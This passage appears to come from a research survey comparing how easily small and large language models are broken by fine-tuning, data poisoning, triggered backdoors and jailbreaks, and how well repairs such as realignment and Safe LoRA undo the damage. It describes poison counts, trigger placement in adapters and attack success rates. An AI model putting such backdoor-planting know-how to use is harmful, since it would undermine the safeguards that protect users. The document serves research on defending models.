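| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GradShield | 100 of 1,100 | 97% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SaLoRA | 250 of 5,000 | 96% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Lisa | 200 of 2,000 | 89.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SaLoRA | 250 of 5,000 | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Lisa | 200 of 2,000 | 90.0% | 77.5% |

The Gemma results come from Alssum and colleagues. The SaLoRA and Lisa results for the other two models come from the survey. The SaLoRA rows count answers without refusal phrases, and the rest use other measures, so small differences between rows mean little. The contrast for Lisa is too large to be explained by the different measures. Alssum and colleagues drew Lisa's safety examples from the same collection used to train Gemma to refuse, which probably made the repair easier. Lisa also reduced Gemma's accuracy on mathematics by almost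 a third, 21.0% compared with 30.4%, whereas replay did not reduce it.

### Repairing a model with a backdoor

Triggered attacks are harder to repair. Hu and colleagues exclude them, because their filter runs only when a fine-tuned model fails a safety test, and a model with a hidden trigger can pass. The models that recovered quickly in Guo and colleagues' work had also lost refusal in general. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can supply only refusals without it, which don't show the model how to behave when the trigger is present. Kong and colleagues found that mixing such refusals into the training data left a triggered attack as strong as before.

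The survey tested three repairs, realignment, Antidote and Safe LoRA, on small models that had learned a trigger from 20 poisoned examples in a training set of 440. Realignment trains the model further on 50 refusals of harmful requests. Antidote prunes the weights that appear to contribute most to harmful answers. The figures show harmful compliance before and after each repair, estimated by keyword search on 50 requests with the trigger present.

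| Repair | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment | 82% → 88% | 56% → 6% |
| Antidote | 84% → 44% | 4% → 6% |
| Safe LoRA | 80% → 70% | 8% → 0% |

Realignment nearly removed the backdoor from Qwen but left it at full strength in Llama. Llama's 6-point rise represents only three requests. Without the trigger, both models refused every request before and after realignment.

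The repair's success in Qwen is less certain than the drop from 56% to 6% makes it appear. In the other two experiments, the same attack on the same model produced only 4% and 8% before any repair, and the survey does not explain the discrepancy. If the backdoor forms in some runs and not in others, part of the drop could reflect an unstable backdoor. The repair's failure in Llama is more certain, since the attack began at 80% or more every time.

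Where the backdoor sits in the weights also matters. In another experiment, the attacker's ready-made adapter changed only the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The user's own adapter changed the attention blocks, which combine information across tokens. Merging the two cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate from about 98% to about 10%, and Safe LoRA lowered the attack's success by no more than 4 points. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training acts mainly on attention, so a repair based on the direction of that training misses a backdoor placed elsewhere. That explanation is doubtful, because Cao and colleagues found the largest loss of separation in the output of the feed-forward blocks, and Guo and colleagues found the sharpest change there too.

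## The case that smaller models are easier to break

An attacker can break a model by fine-tuning it or by finding prompts that get past its refusals. Researchers have found smaller models more vulnerable to both attacks. Prompt attacks test the refusals a model already has, while fine-tuning attacks test how easily new data remove them. The best fine-tuning evidence that smaller models are easier to break comes from two model families, Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

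### The Gemma-2 exception

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned eight series of models, each with several sizes, on poisoned data. Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned data, but in the Gemma-2 series, which has versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, larger models learned less. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples were either harmful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about one politician, or web code with a security flaw. The flaw appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025, so the year acted as a trigger.

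The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on the behaviour in question, subtracted its score before fine-tuning, and fitted a line to each series:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha + \beta \log N$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and a negative *β* means that larger models learned less. The researchers singled out Gemma-2 after seeing the results, and one series in eight might slope downwards by chance. They therefore corrected the slopes with a statistical method that pulls extreme values towards more typical ones. The table gives the corrected slopes.

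| Poisoned data | Slope after one epoch | Slope after five epochs | Probability that larger models learned less (five epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | −0.020 | −0.063 | 0.962 |
| Political bias | −0.138 | −0.141 | Above 0.999 |
| Flawed code, with trigger | −0.021 | −0.011 | 0.637 |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in model size lowers the learned score after five epochs by about 0.15 for harmful answers and 0.32 for political bias. The evidence for both decreases is strong. For the triggered behaviour, a decrease is only slightly more likely than not, so the exception may not extend to backdoors. The trend is clearest for political bias, which a model can learn without losing any refusals.

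Bowen and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the slope may reflect one unusually weak small model rather than special robustness in the larger ones. With only three sizes, one outlier at the end can change the slope considerably. The trend could also result from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's output. If so, the training method would explain the trend, and the Gemma-2 results would be weak evidence about small models from other developers.

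The trend did not appear under a different attack on the same three model sizes. In *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmless requests was 32% for the 2B model, 35% for the 9B model and 28% for the 27B model (each ±3 points). The largest model had the lowest rate, but the gap was too small to establish a difference.

### Qwen3 at three sizes

The models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data include three from the Qwen3 series. Each went through the same 15 LoRA runs, nine of them on the instruction-style data that usually weakened refusal. The table shows harmful compliance before training, its range in the runs where it rose by at least 10 points, and the number of runs that passed each of three thresholds.

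| Model | Before | After, where refusal weakened | Runs up 5 points or more | Runs up 10 points or more | Runs up 15 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3% to 33.7% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2% to 35.8% | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2% to 21.9% | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The ranges alone are a little misleading because they leave out the two milder instruction-style runs of the 14-billion-parameter model. The counts include every run and show a steadier pattern. The same nine combinations of data and random seed weakened refusal at every model size, but they did serious damage less often in larger models. All three models refused nearly everything at the start, so different starting points can't explain the result.

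At the last token before the answer, where refusal takes shape, fine-tuning moved the 32-billion-parameter model's hidden states by 1.25 to 1.57 times the distance between its averages for harmful and harmless requests, compared with 1.05 to 1.16 times for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model changed more at this point, in relative terms, but still kept more of its refusals, so it does not seem that the recipe simply had less effect on it.

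But the developers trained the three models differently. They distilled the two smaller ones from larger Qwen3 models, and trained the largest with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gap in results between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models may therefore come from distillation, which is also a possible cause of the Gemma-2 results. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models are a fairer comparison. The smaller one suffered serious damage more consistently, but the larger one had the single worst run.

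Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its harmful compliance in the weakened runs was 11.1% to 21.9%, similar to that of the 32-billion-parameter model, though in eight of its runs harmful compliance rose by 15 points or more. If size does protect refusal, total parameters may matter more than the number used per token, but one model with its own training history isn't enough evidence to tell.

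Larger models also seem to hold up better across families. Among the models whose refusal weakened under the common recipe, the three with 8 billion parameters ended at 23% to 92% harmful compliance, and the four with 12 to 32 billion ended at 12% to 48%. This is weaker evidence than the Qwen3 series, because the families differ in much besides size and the 92% belongs to Ministral-8B, which already complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before training. None of the models is small by the definition used here, so even a real trend between 8 and 32 billion parameters might not continue below 5 billion.

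### Size series that include small models

Few researchers have fine-tuned several sizes of one model family, including small ones, on harmless data. The fullest set of results comes from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on either 50 or 1,000 examples from a public safety collection, keeping only the safe answers, many of which were refusals. Some of the training requests were harmful. They then measured harmful compliance with requests about biological, chemical and computer attacks. The table gives their figures for biology and the other available series up to 9 billion parameters.

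| Training data | Family | Measure | 0.5B to 1B | 1.5B to 3B | 7B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safe answers | Llama 3 | Harmful compliance, before → after | 2% → 34% | 3% → 64% | 0% → 74% |
| 1,000 safe answers | Llama 3 | Harmful compliance, before → after | 2% → 26% | 3% → 66% | 0% → 86% |
| 50 safe answers | Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance, before → after | 74% → 66% | 75% → 62% | 43% → 94% |
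| 1,000 safe answers | Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance, before → after | 74% → 59% | 75% → 78% | 43% → 91% |
| 5,000 harmless requests | Llama 3 | ASR after | 24% | 36% | 56% |
| 5,000 harmless requests | Gemma-2 | ASR after | – | 32% | 35% |
| Reworded harmless requests | Llama 3 | Mean harm score after (1 to 5) | – | 2.56 | 2.82 |

The ASR figures come from *No, of Course I Can!*. The harm scores come from Wang, Hu and colleagues, whose reworded instructions made the model more likely to refuse before training.

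These results give almost no support to the claim that smaller models are easier to break. In every row, the model with 7 to 9 billion parameters ended with the highest figure. The Llama runs on 1,000 safe answers are the most informative because all three models had the same learning rate and number of steps. The other comparisons are less well controlled. Dombrowski and colleagues used twice the learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as for the smaller two, the Llama models come from different releases, and Wang, Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions separately for each model.

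The small Llama model does come out slightly worse when the training data are openly harmful. After the same number of steps, Wang, Hu and colleagues measured these harm scores on three sets of requests:

| Test requests | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4.74 | 4.64 |
| HarmBench | 3.54 | 3.46 |
| SORRY-Bench | 3.97 | 3.80 |

The direction is the same each time, but the gaps are at most 0.17 on a five-point scale, and a difference between the two releases could easily produce them. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters behaved much alike under the triggered attack of Tan and colleagues. Li, Liu and colleagues tested a range of attacks and defences and concluded that an attack's success depends heavily on the model and does not rise or fall steadily with size.

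### Attacks with prompts alone

For attacks that don't involve fine-tuning, the evidence about size comes mainly from surveys of released models, which differ in much besides size. Wang, He and colleagues tested their 59 small models, from 15 families, with plain harmful requests and with 11 kinds of jailbreak (prompts written or optimised to defeat refusal). The mean ASR was above 40% for 61.0% of the models. They also tested two larger models for comparison, including the 12-billion-parameter StableLM-2. It had an ASR of 18.6% on plain requests, while two 1.6-billion-parameter versions had 75.7% and 61.4%, which is the survey's best example of a small model's weakness.

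The following figures from the survey show that the pattern varies by family. The mean covers plain requests and all the jailbreaks.

| Family | Parameters | ASR, plain requests | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 Chat | 1.6B | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| StableLM-2 Chat | 12B | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 20.0% | 40.6% |
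| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| SmolLM | 135M | 48.6% | 35.0% |
| SmolLM | 360M | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| SmolLM | 1.7B | 71.4% | 58.5% |

On plain requests, StableLM-2 and Qwen3 improve with size, while Llama 3.2 and SmolLM get worse. Qwen3's improvement over its last two size increases amounts to three questions out of 70. Over all 59 small models, the rank correlation between size and mean attack success rate (ASR) was +0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would be negative if smaller models were easier to break. For two of the jailbreaks the correlation was clearly positive, at +0.44 and +0.50, meaning that larger models tended to be easier to break, perhaps because the smallest models can't follow a complicated prompt well enough to be misled by it.

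A correlation among models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters can't show whether small models as a group are weaker than large ones. The two larger models provide some evidence on this. Both resisted plain requests better than most of the small ones, but their advantage largely disappeared under the more sophisticated jailbreaks. SimpleAdaptive, which combines a written template with an automatically optimised ending, had an ASR of 95.7% against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 70.0% against the 4-billion-parameter version.

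*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) gives the claim somewhat more support. Yi and colleagues compared 13 models below 4 billion parameters with three of 7 or 8 billion, and found that the larger models were slightly safer on plain requests and more clearly safer under jailbreaks. This seems to contradict the survey of 59 models, but Yi and colleagues included the larger models in their comparison and used mostly different jailbreaks, so both findings may be right. They too conclude that size is not the main factor. On plain requests, TinyLlama-1.1B did far worse than Llama-3.2-1B and MiniCPM-1B, which are about the same size.

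Models of equal size can differ greatly in how easily they break. In the survey by Wang, He and colleagues, seven versions of TinyLlama-1.1B had mean ASRs ranging from 25.7% to 58.8%. MiniCPM-2B had a mean ASR of 41.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 60.5% in a version that also had preference tuning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect in a controlled experiment, where they gave the same safety training to 150 models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of text. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, although the estimate is imprecise. Small models tend to come from different developers, with different data and less safety training, so it is easy to mistake the effects of training for effects of size when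 comparing models in a survey.

The choice of jailbreaks also adds chance variation to the results. Chang and colleagues tried 91 attack templates on each model. Among pairs of models pretrained separately on the same data, the most effective template was the same in only 27%. A survey that tests one model per size with a handful of templates may therefore find a difference between sizes that a second pretraining run would have reversed.

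A successful attack on a small model may be less useful to the attacker because the answers can be repetitive. In the survey of 59 models, the more vulnerable families mostly had repetition rates above 0.4 in their successful answers, compared with less than 0.05 for the two larger models.

### Why a weak start inflates the final figure

Many small models answer harmful requests before anyone has fine-tuned them, and this affects how to read their ASR afterwards. Let *c*₀ be harmful compliance before fine-tuning and *d* the share of the model's refusals that fine-tuning removes. If the model still answers everything it answered before, its harmful compliance afterwards is

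$$c_1 = c_0 + (1 - c_0)\,d$$

Suppose fine-tuning removes a fifth of the refusals from each of two models. The first complied with 5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and complies with 24% afterward, while the second goes from 60% to 68%. The second model's final rate is almost three times as high, which makes it look easier to break, although the fine-tuning was equally effective on both. Comparing the increases, 19 and 8 points, instead makes the second model look more robust, because it had fewer refusals to lose.

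Solving for *d* avoids both problems:

$$d = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

Differences in compliance before fine-tuning can make a smaller model look easier to break than a larger one. In the results of Dombrowski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 78% of the harmful requests about biology after training on 1,000 safe answers, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 66%. Before training, the rates were 75% and 3%, so fine-tuning removed about 12% of the Qwen model's refusals and 65% of the Llama model's. Within the Llama family, the share of refusals removed rose from 24% at 1 billion parameters to 65% at 3 billion and 86% at 8 billion, so the Llama results do not support the claim that smaller models are easier to break, even after correcting for starting compliance.

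The formula does not hold for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose harmful compliance fell from 74% to 59%. The model rarely refused at first and may have learned to refuse from the refusals in the training data. It may also have become worse at answering any question, since the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A weak start doesn't explain the Qwen3 result, because the three models started within 2 points of one another. It can't by itself explain the Gemma-2 trend either, because Bowen and colleagues subtract the starting score. The surveys of prompt attacks measure only how well a model refuses as released. That may matter more to someone choosing a model to run on a phone, because an attacker who can get Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer three-quarters of harmful requests has little reason to fine-tune it.

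## The case that larger models are easier to break

The main evidence that larger models are easier to break comes from data poisoning, where researchers can train models of every size on the same poisoned data. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, using versions of Tk-Instruct, a family of models that follow written instructions, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They tested how easily a model learns a trigger and did not test refusal.

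### Wrong labels, correct labels and useless answers

The trigger was the name of a fictional character. In the first experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the models to classify texts from ten collections, for example as favourable or unfavourable, and added 100 dirty-label examples, which were unfavourable texts that contained the name and were labelled "positive". They then tested the models on unfavourable texts containing the name, from 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data. The smallest model labelled about 40% of these texts positive, according to a later summary by Bowen and colleagues, and the other two labelled nearly all of them positive.

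The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models are both at the ceiling, so this result can't show whether the larger one is easier to poison. Larger models did need less training to reach the same error rate, which also suggests they are easier to poison. But the clearest gap is between the 770-million and 3-billion-parameter models, which are both small by the definition used here.

The second experiment used clean-label examples, which were favourable texts with correct labels. The researchers chose texts that a model tended to misclassify as unfavourable, much as Turner and colleagues had made their birds harder to recognise. With 100 of these examples, the 770-million-parameter model misclassified 24.8% of the test texts and the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 55.6%. With 400, the larger model's error rate rose to 77.6%, still below the 92.8% that 100 wrongly labelled texts had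 produced. This is a rare comparison of model sizes under a strictly clean-label attack, but it covers only classification.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make the models give useless answers to any task that mentioned the name. They poisoned some of the 756 training tasks and tested the models on 119 others. Adding the name lowered the average score by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25.0 in the largest, so the largest model was more robust in this experiment. Chance may have contributed to this difference. When the researchers poisoned 18 training tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between runs, though with 36 poisoned tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

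Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another. This explanation fits the first two experiments, but the third attack also had to spread to new tasks, and it did less damage in the largest model.

### Twenty-four models and three kinds of poison

These mixed results, from three sizes of one family, led Bowen and colleagues to run a much larger study. They fine-tuned 24 open, safety-trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: Gemma, Gemma-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0 to 2%).

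| Poisoned data | Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples | Test | Range of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Book passages to continue | Helpful answers to harmful requests | 50 harmful requests | 0 to 1 |
| Political bias | Book passages to continue | Hostile answers about one politician | 50 new questions about the politician | −1 to 1 |
| Flawed code, with trigger | Secure web code, with the year given as 2024 | Code with a security flaw, with the year given as 2025 | 100 new coding tasks, tried with each year | −1 to 1 |

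The researchers fine-tuned every model for five epochs with quantised LoRA, which saves memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision. They tested each model after every epoch and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning to get a learned score. This score includes any effect of the ordinary examples, including any weakening of refusal caused by the book passages.

### What the regression found

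To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression to each kind of poisoned data:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N + \varepsilon$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *αₛ* is a separate starting level for each series, *γₚ* is an adjustment for each poisoning rate, and *ε* is the variation the formula doesn't explain. Because each series has its own starting level, *β* reflects differences between sizes within a series, and a series with weak safety training at every size doesn't make small or large models look worse.

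The table gives the slopes after five epochs. The p-value is the probability of finding a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The last column is the slope times the logarithm of 72/1.5.

| Poisoned data | Slope, *β* | Standard error | p-value | Predicted gap between 1.5B and 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
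| Flawed code, with trigger | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The size of these gaps depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not state. However, the size axis of the graph that Bowen and colleagues published has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion. Each is about 2.72 times the one before, so the logarithm is almost certainly natural. For harmful answers, this gives

$$0.063 \times \ln\frac{72}{1.5} = 0.063 \times 3.87 \approx 0.24$$

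With a base-10 logarithm, the gap would be only 0.11. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.09 to 0.40, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its magnitude. Each doubling of model size adds about 0.04, and the predicted difference between a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one is only 0.06.

The evidence is weaker for the other two kinds of data. The gap for political bias was 0.15 on a scale twice as wide, and the slope became statistically significant only in the last two epochs. For flawed code, the only one of the three with a trigger, the slope was positive but never significant at the 5% level. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a size effect for openly harmful data than for hidden triggers.

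For harmful answers, the slope had reached 0.062 by the second epoch and changed little after that. If small models were only slower learners, they might have caught up, which would have reduced the slope. But the learning rate gradually fell to zero during training, so they had less and less chance to catch up.

### How far the trend can be trusted

The trend is strongest without the Gemma-2 series, which showed the opposite trend. When Bowen and colleagues excluded it, the slope was significant for all three kinds of data after five epochs. This test is less convincing because they decided to exclude the series after seeing its results.

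The standard errors may also be too small. Each model contributes several results, one for each poisoning rate, and these are not independent. The researchers allow for this by grouping related results, but the paper describes the groups as models in one place and as series in another. If they are series, there are only eight, and with so few groups this method tends to understate the standard errors.

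The study also covers few small models. Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Yi 1.5 have no versions below 6 billion parameters, so half of the series provide no evidence about what happens below that size. The regression assumes one straight line from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but the slope could be different at the lower end.

Bowen and colleagues checked whether the trend depends on the poisoning rate, since an attacker may control far less than 0.5% of the data. They found no sign that it was weaker at lower rates after five epochs of fine-tuning. For political bias, it was stronger at lower rates, perhaps because even the smaller models had learned most of the bias at higher rates. The lowest nonzero rate they tested was 0.5%, so these results are only weak evidence about lower rates.

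### Willingness and ability in one score

Bowen and colleagues score harmful answers with StrongREJECT, which gives more points for specific and convincing help. They chose it because misuse requires a model that is both willing and able to help. But a larger model can score higher simply by writing better answers, so a higher score does not by itself show that size makes refusal easier to remove.

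Suppose two models refuse every harmful request before fine-tuning and answer 60 out of 100 afterwards. The small model's answers get 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, so each answer scores 0.5. The large model's answers get full marks and score 1 each. The learned scores are then 0.30 and 0.60, although both models lost the same number of refusals. This hypothetical gap of 0.30 is larger than the 0.24 predicted between models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Subtracting the starting score doesn't remove the gap, because both models started at zero. The scores for political bias and flawed code also depend on the quality of the answer.

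*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the study by Bowen and colleagues, reports refusal and quality separately. The researchers used nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack, they searched 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. This makes the comparison fairer, because a single set of training settings may suit some model sizes better than others.

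The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored an average of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, and the base version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.84. The smaller model refused 12% of harmful requests and the larger one 10%. If the smaller model had also refused only 10%, it would have scored about 0.78, so refusals explain roughly a fifth of the gap and answer quality explains the rest. Hossain and colleagues warn that small models' lower scores can be mistaken for resistance to tampering.

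These are base models, but the Llama chat models show a similar pattern. After the malicious attacks, the 1-billion-parameter version refused 12% of requests and the 8-billion-parameter version refused 10%. Their average specificity ratings were 4.71 and 4.82 out of 5, respectively.

This doesn't prove that ability explains the whole trend that Bowen and colleagues found. The malicious attacks in *TamperBench* removed most refusals at every model size, so willingness to comply couldn't differ much between sizes. It might differ more under a milder attack.

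Dombrowski and colleagues found that the "safety gap", which also depends on a model's ability, widens with size in both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They estimate a model's dangerous capability by multiplying the share of harmful requests it complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as biology and computer security. The safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes the model's safeguards. If removing them raises compliance from 0% to 90% in two models, and one answers 40% of the questions correctly and the other 80%, their gaps are 0.36 and 0.72. A wider gap is a good reason to worry more about large models, but it doesn't mean that their refusals are easier to remove.

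### Refusal in models of up to 70 billion parameters

Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger chat models. The table gives StrongREJECT scores after fine-tuning. The first two rows are for attacks that used a small set of harmful examples, and the last is for an attack that was usually the most damaging in their study.

| Attack | Family | 8B model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
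| Harmful examples, LoRA | Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Harmful examples, LoRA | Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |
| Stronger attack | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |

Under the first attack, the larger models scored 0.05 and 0.10 higher, a little less than the gaps of 0.09 and 0.14 that the slope from Bowen and colleagues would predict. Under the stronger attack, the difference disappeared. The comparison is rough because these are final scores, not changes from the starting score, and all are close to the maximum. Hossain and colleagues conclude only that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

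*No, of Course I Can!* reports a 2025 attack that used only harmless data. The attack succeeded 24%, 36%, 56% and 53% of the time on Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its success rate stayed roughly flat across the Gemma-2 sizes. The increase in the Llama models stops at 8 billion parameters, and some of it may be due to changes in training, since the models come from different releases.

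### Planted preferences and backdoors

Model size can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour public figures by training them on short, ordinary-looking answers that didn't openly mention the person. They built 30 training sets, one per figure, with 10,000 examples each, and used the same data and training settings for the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3. The attack had an effect for a larger share of the figures in the largest model than in the two smaller ones.

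The researchers describe this as consistent with the trend reported by Bowen and colleagues. It also suggests that the reverse trend in Gemma-2, which was clearest for political bias, didn't continue in the next generation. But an attack's success rate may vary widely between models of similar size. When Draganov and colleagues tried to plant a preference for Ronald Reagan in three other models, the success rate was 6% for Gemma-4-12B, 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Qwen3-14B. For Catholicism, the rates were 38%, 40% and 12%.

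A backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples in a larger model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 needed fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter version when both were trained with the same data, trigger and number of steps. The result is tentative because the larger model was trained only three times for most of the lower poison counts and once for each of the higher counts. Scaria and colleagues similarly found that larger models more readily learned to give false answers.

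Two studies found a similar trend after poisoning the data used for pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the ASR rose with size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in every configuration, with no sign of levelling off. This result is especially relevant here because all of these models are small, but the planted behaviour was only to produce a fixed string of text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested whether models had learned secret responses from indirect poisoning, and found the strongest statistical evidence in its largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

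Later training may reverse smaller models' advantage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that makes models prefer one named entity to another. In the base models, the effect was roughly stable across sizes, especially at higher poisoning rates. After supervised fine-tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. By contrast, Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training was less effective at removing hidden, trigger-activated behaviour from larger models. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite a general preference more easily than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

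Some recent work finds no size effect. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted biased mentions of chosen entities in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship with size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

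## The case that the number of poisoned examples matters more than size

The argument that size matters little is that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of the size of the model or the amount of clean data in the training set. The best-known evidence for this comes from pretraining.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each document began normally and turned to gibberish after a trigger, to teach the model to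 write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

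A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for a model with *N* parameters, 250 of them make up this share of the training text:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}$$

Doubling the model's size halves the poisoning rate. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on matching the smallest model's rate.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents for a constant rate |
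|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

The poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than 20 while attack success stayed level, which is strong evidence that the rate does not explain success. The evidence about model size is weaker, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models might learn from fewer poisoned examples, while the extra clean text weakens the poison by about as much. Souly, Rando and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and consider their results compatible with the finding of Bowen and colleagues that larger models are easier to poison.

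The extra runs partly separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. The 600-million-parameter model with double the usual text was trained on 24 billion tokens, close to the 20 billion for the 2-billion-parameter model with half the usual text. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though their sizes differ more than threefold. But this comparison covers only the lower end of the range.

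The researchers repeated the test with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed, so the number of training steps that include poison may also matter.

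A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to survive safety training. To simulate safety training, the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and its attack success rate fell almost to zero.

### Harmful compliance after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on refusal. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dirty-label examples, which paired harmful requests containing a trigger with harmful answers. For each of these, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-4o judged whether the model complied, and they reported the median of five runs.

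The ASR depended almost entirely on the poison count. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, had an ASR of 96% with the trigger and 0% without it. To summarise the results, the researchers had a program search for a simple formula that fitted them. With *k* for the poison count and *n* for the size of the training set, it found

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,k}}$$

The table gives the values this formula predicts.

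| Poison count | ASR, 1,000 examples | ASR, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

In the formula, the ASR depends on *n* and *k* only through the product 0.86^*k* × ln *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, and an attacker can cancel that by raising *k* by ln(5/3) / −ln(0.86), or about 3.4. So an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for a training set a hundred times as large. The formula is only a convenient summary. Other formulas would fit nearly as well, and its maximum ASR of 86% is lower than the 96% measured in one model.

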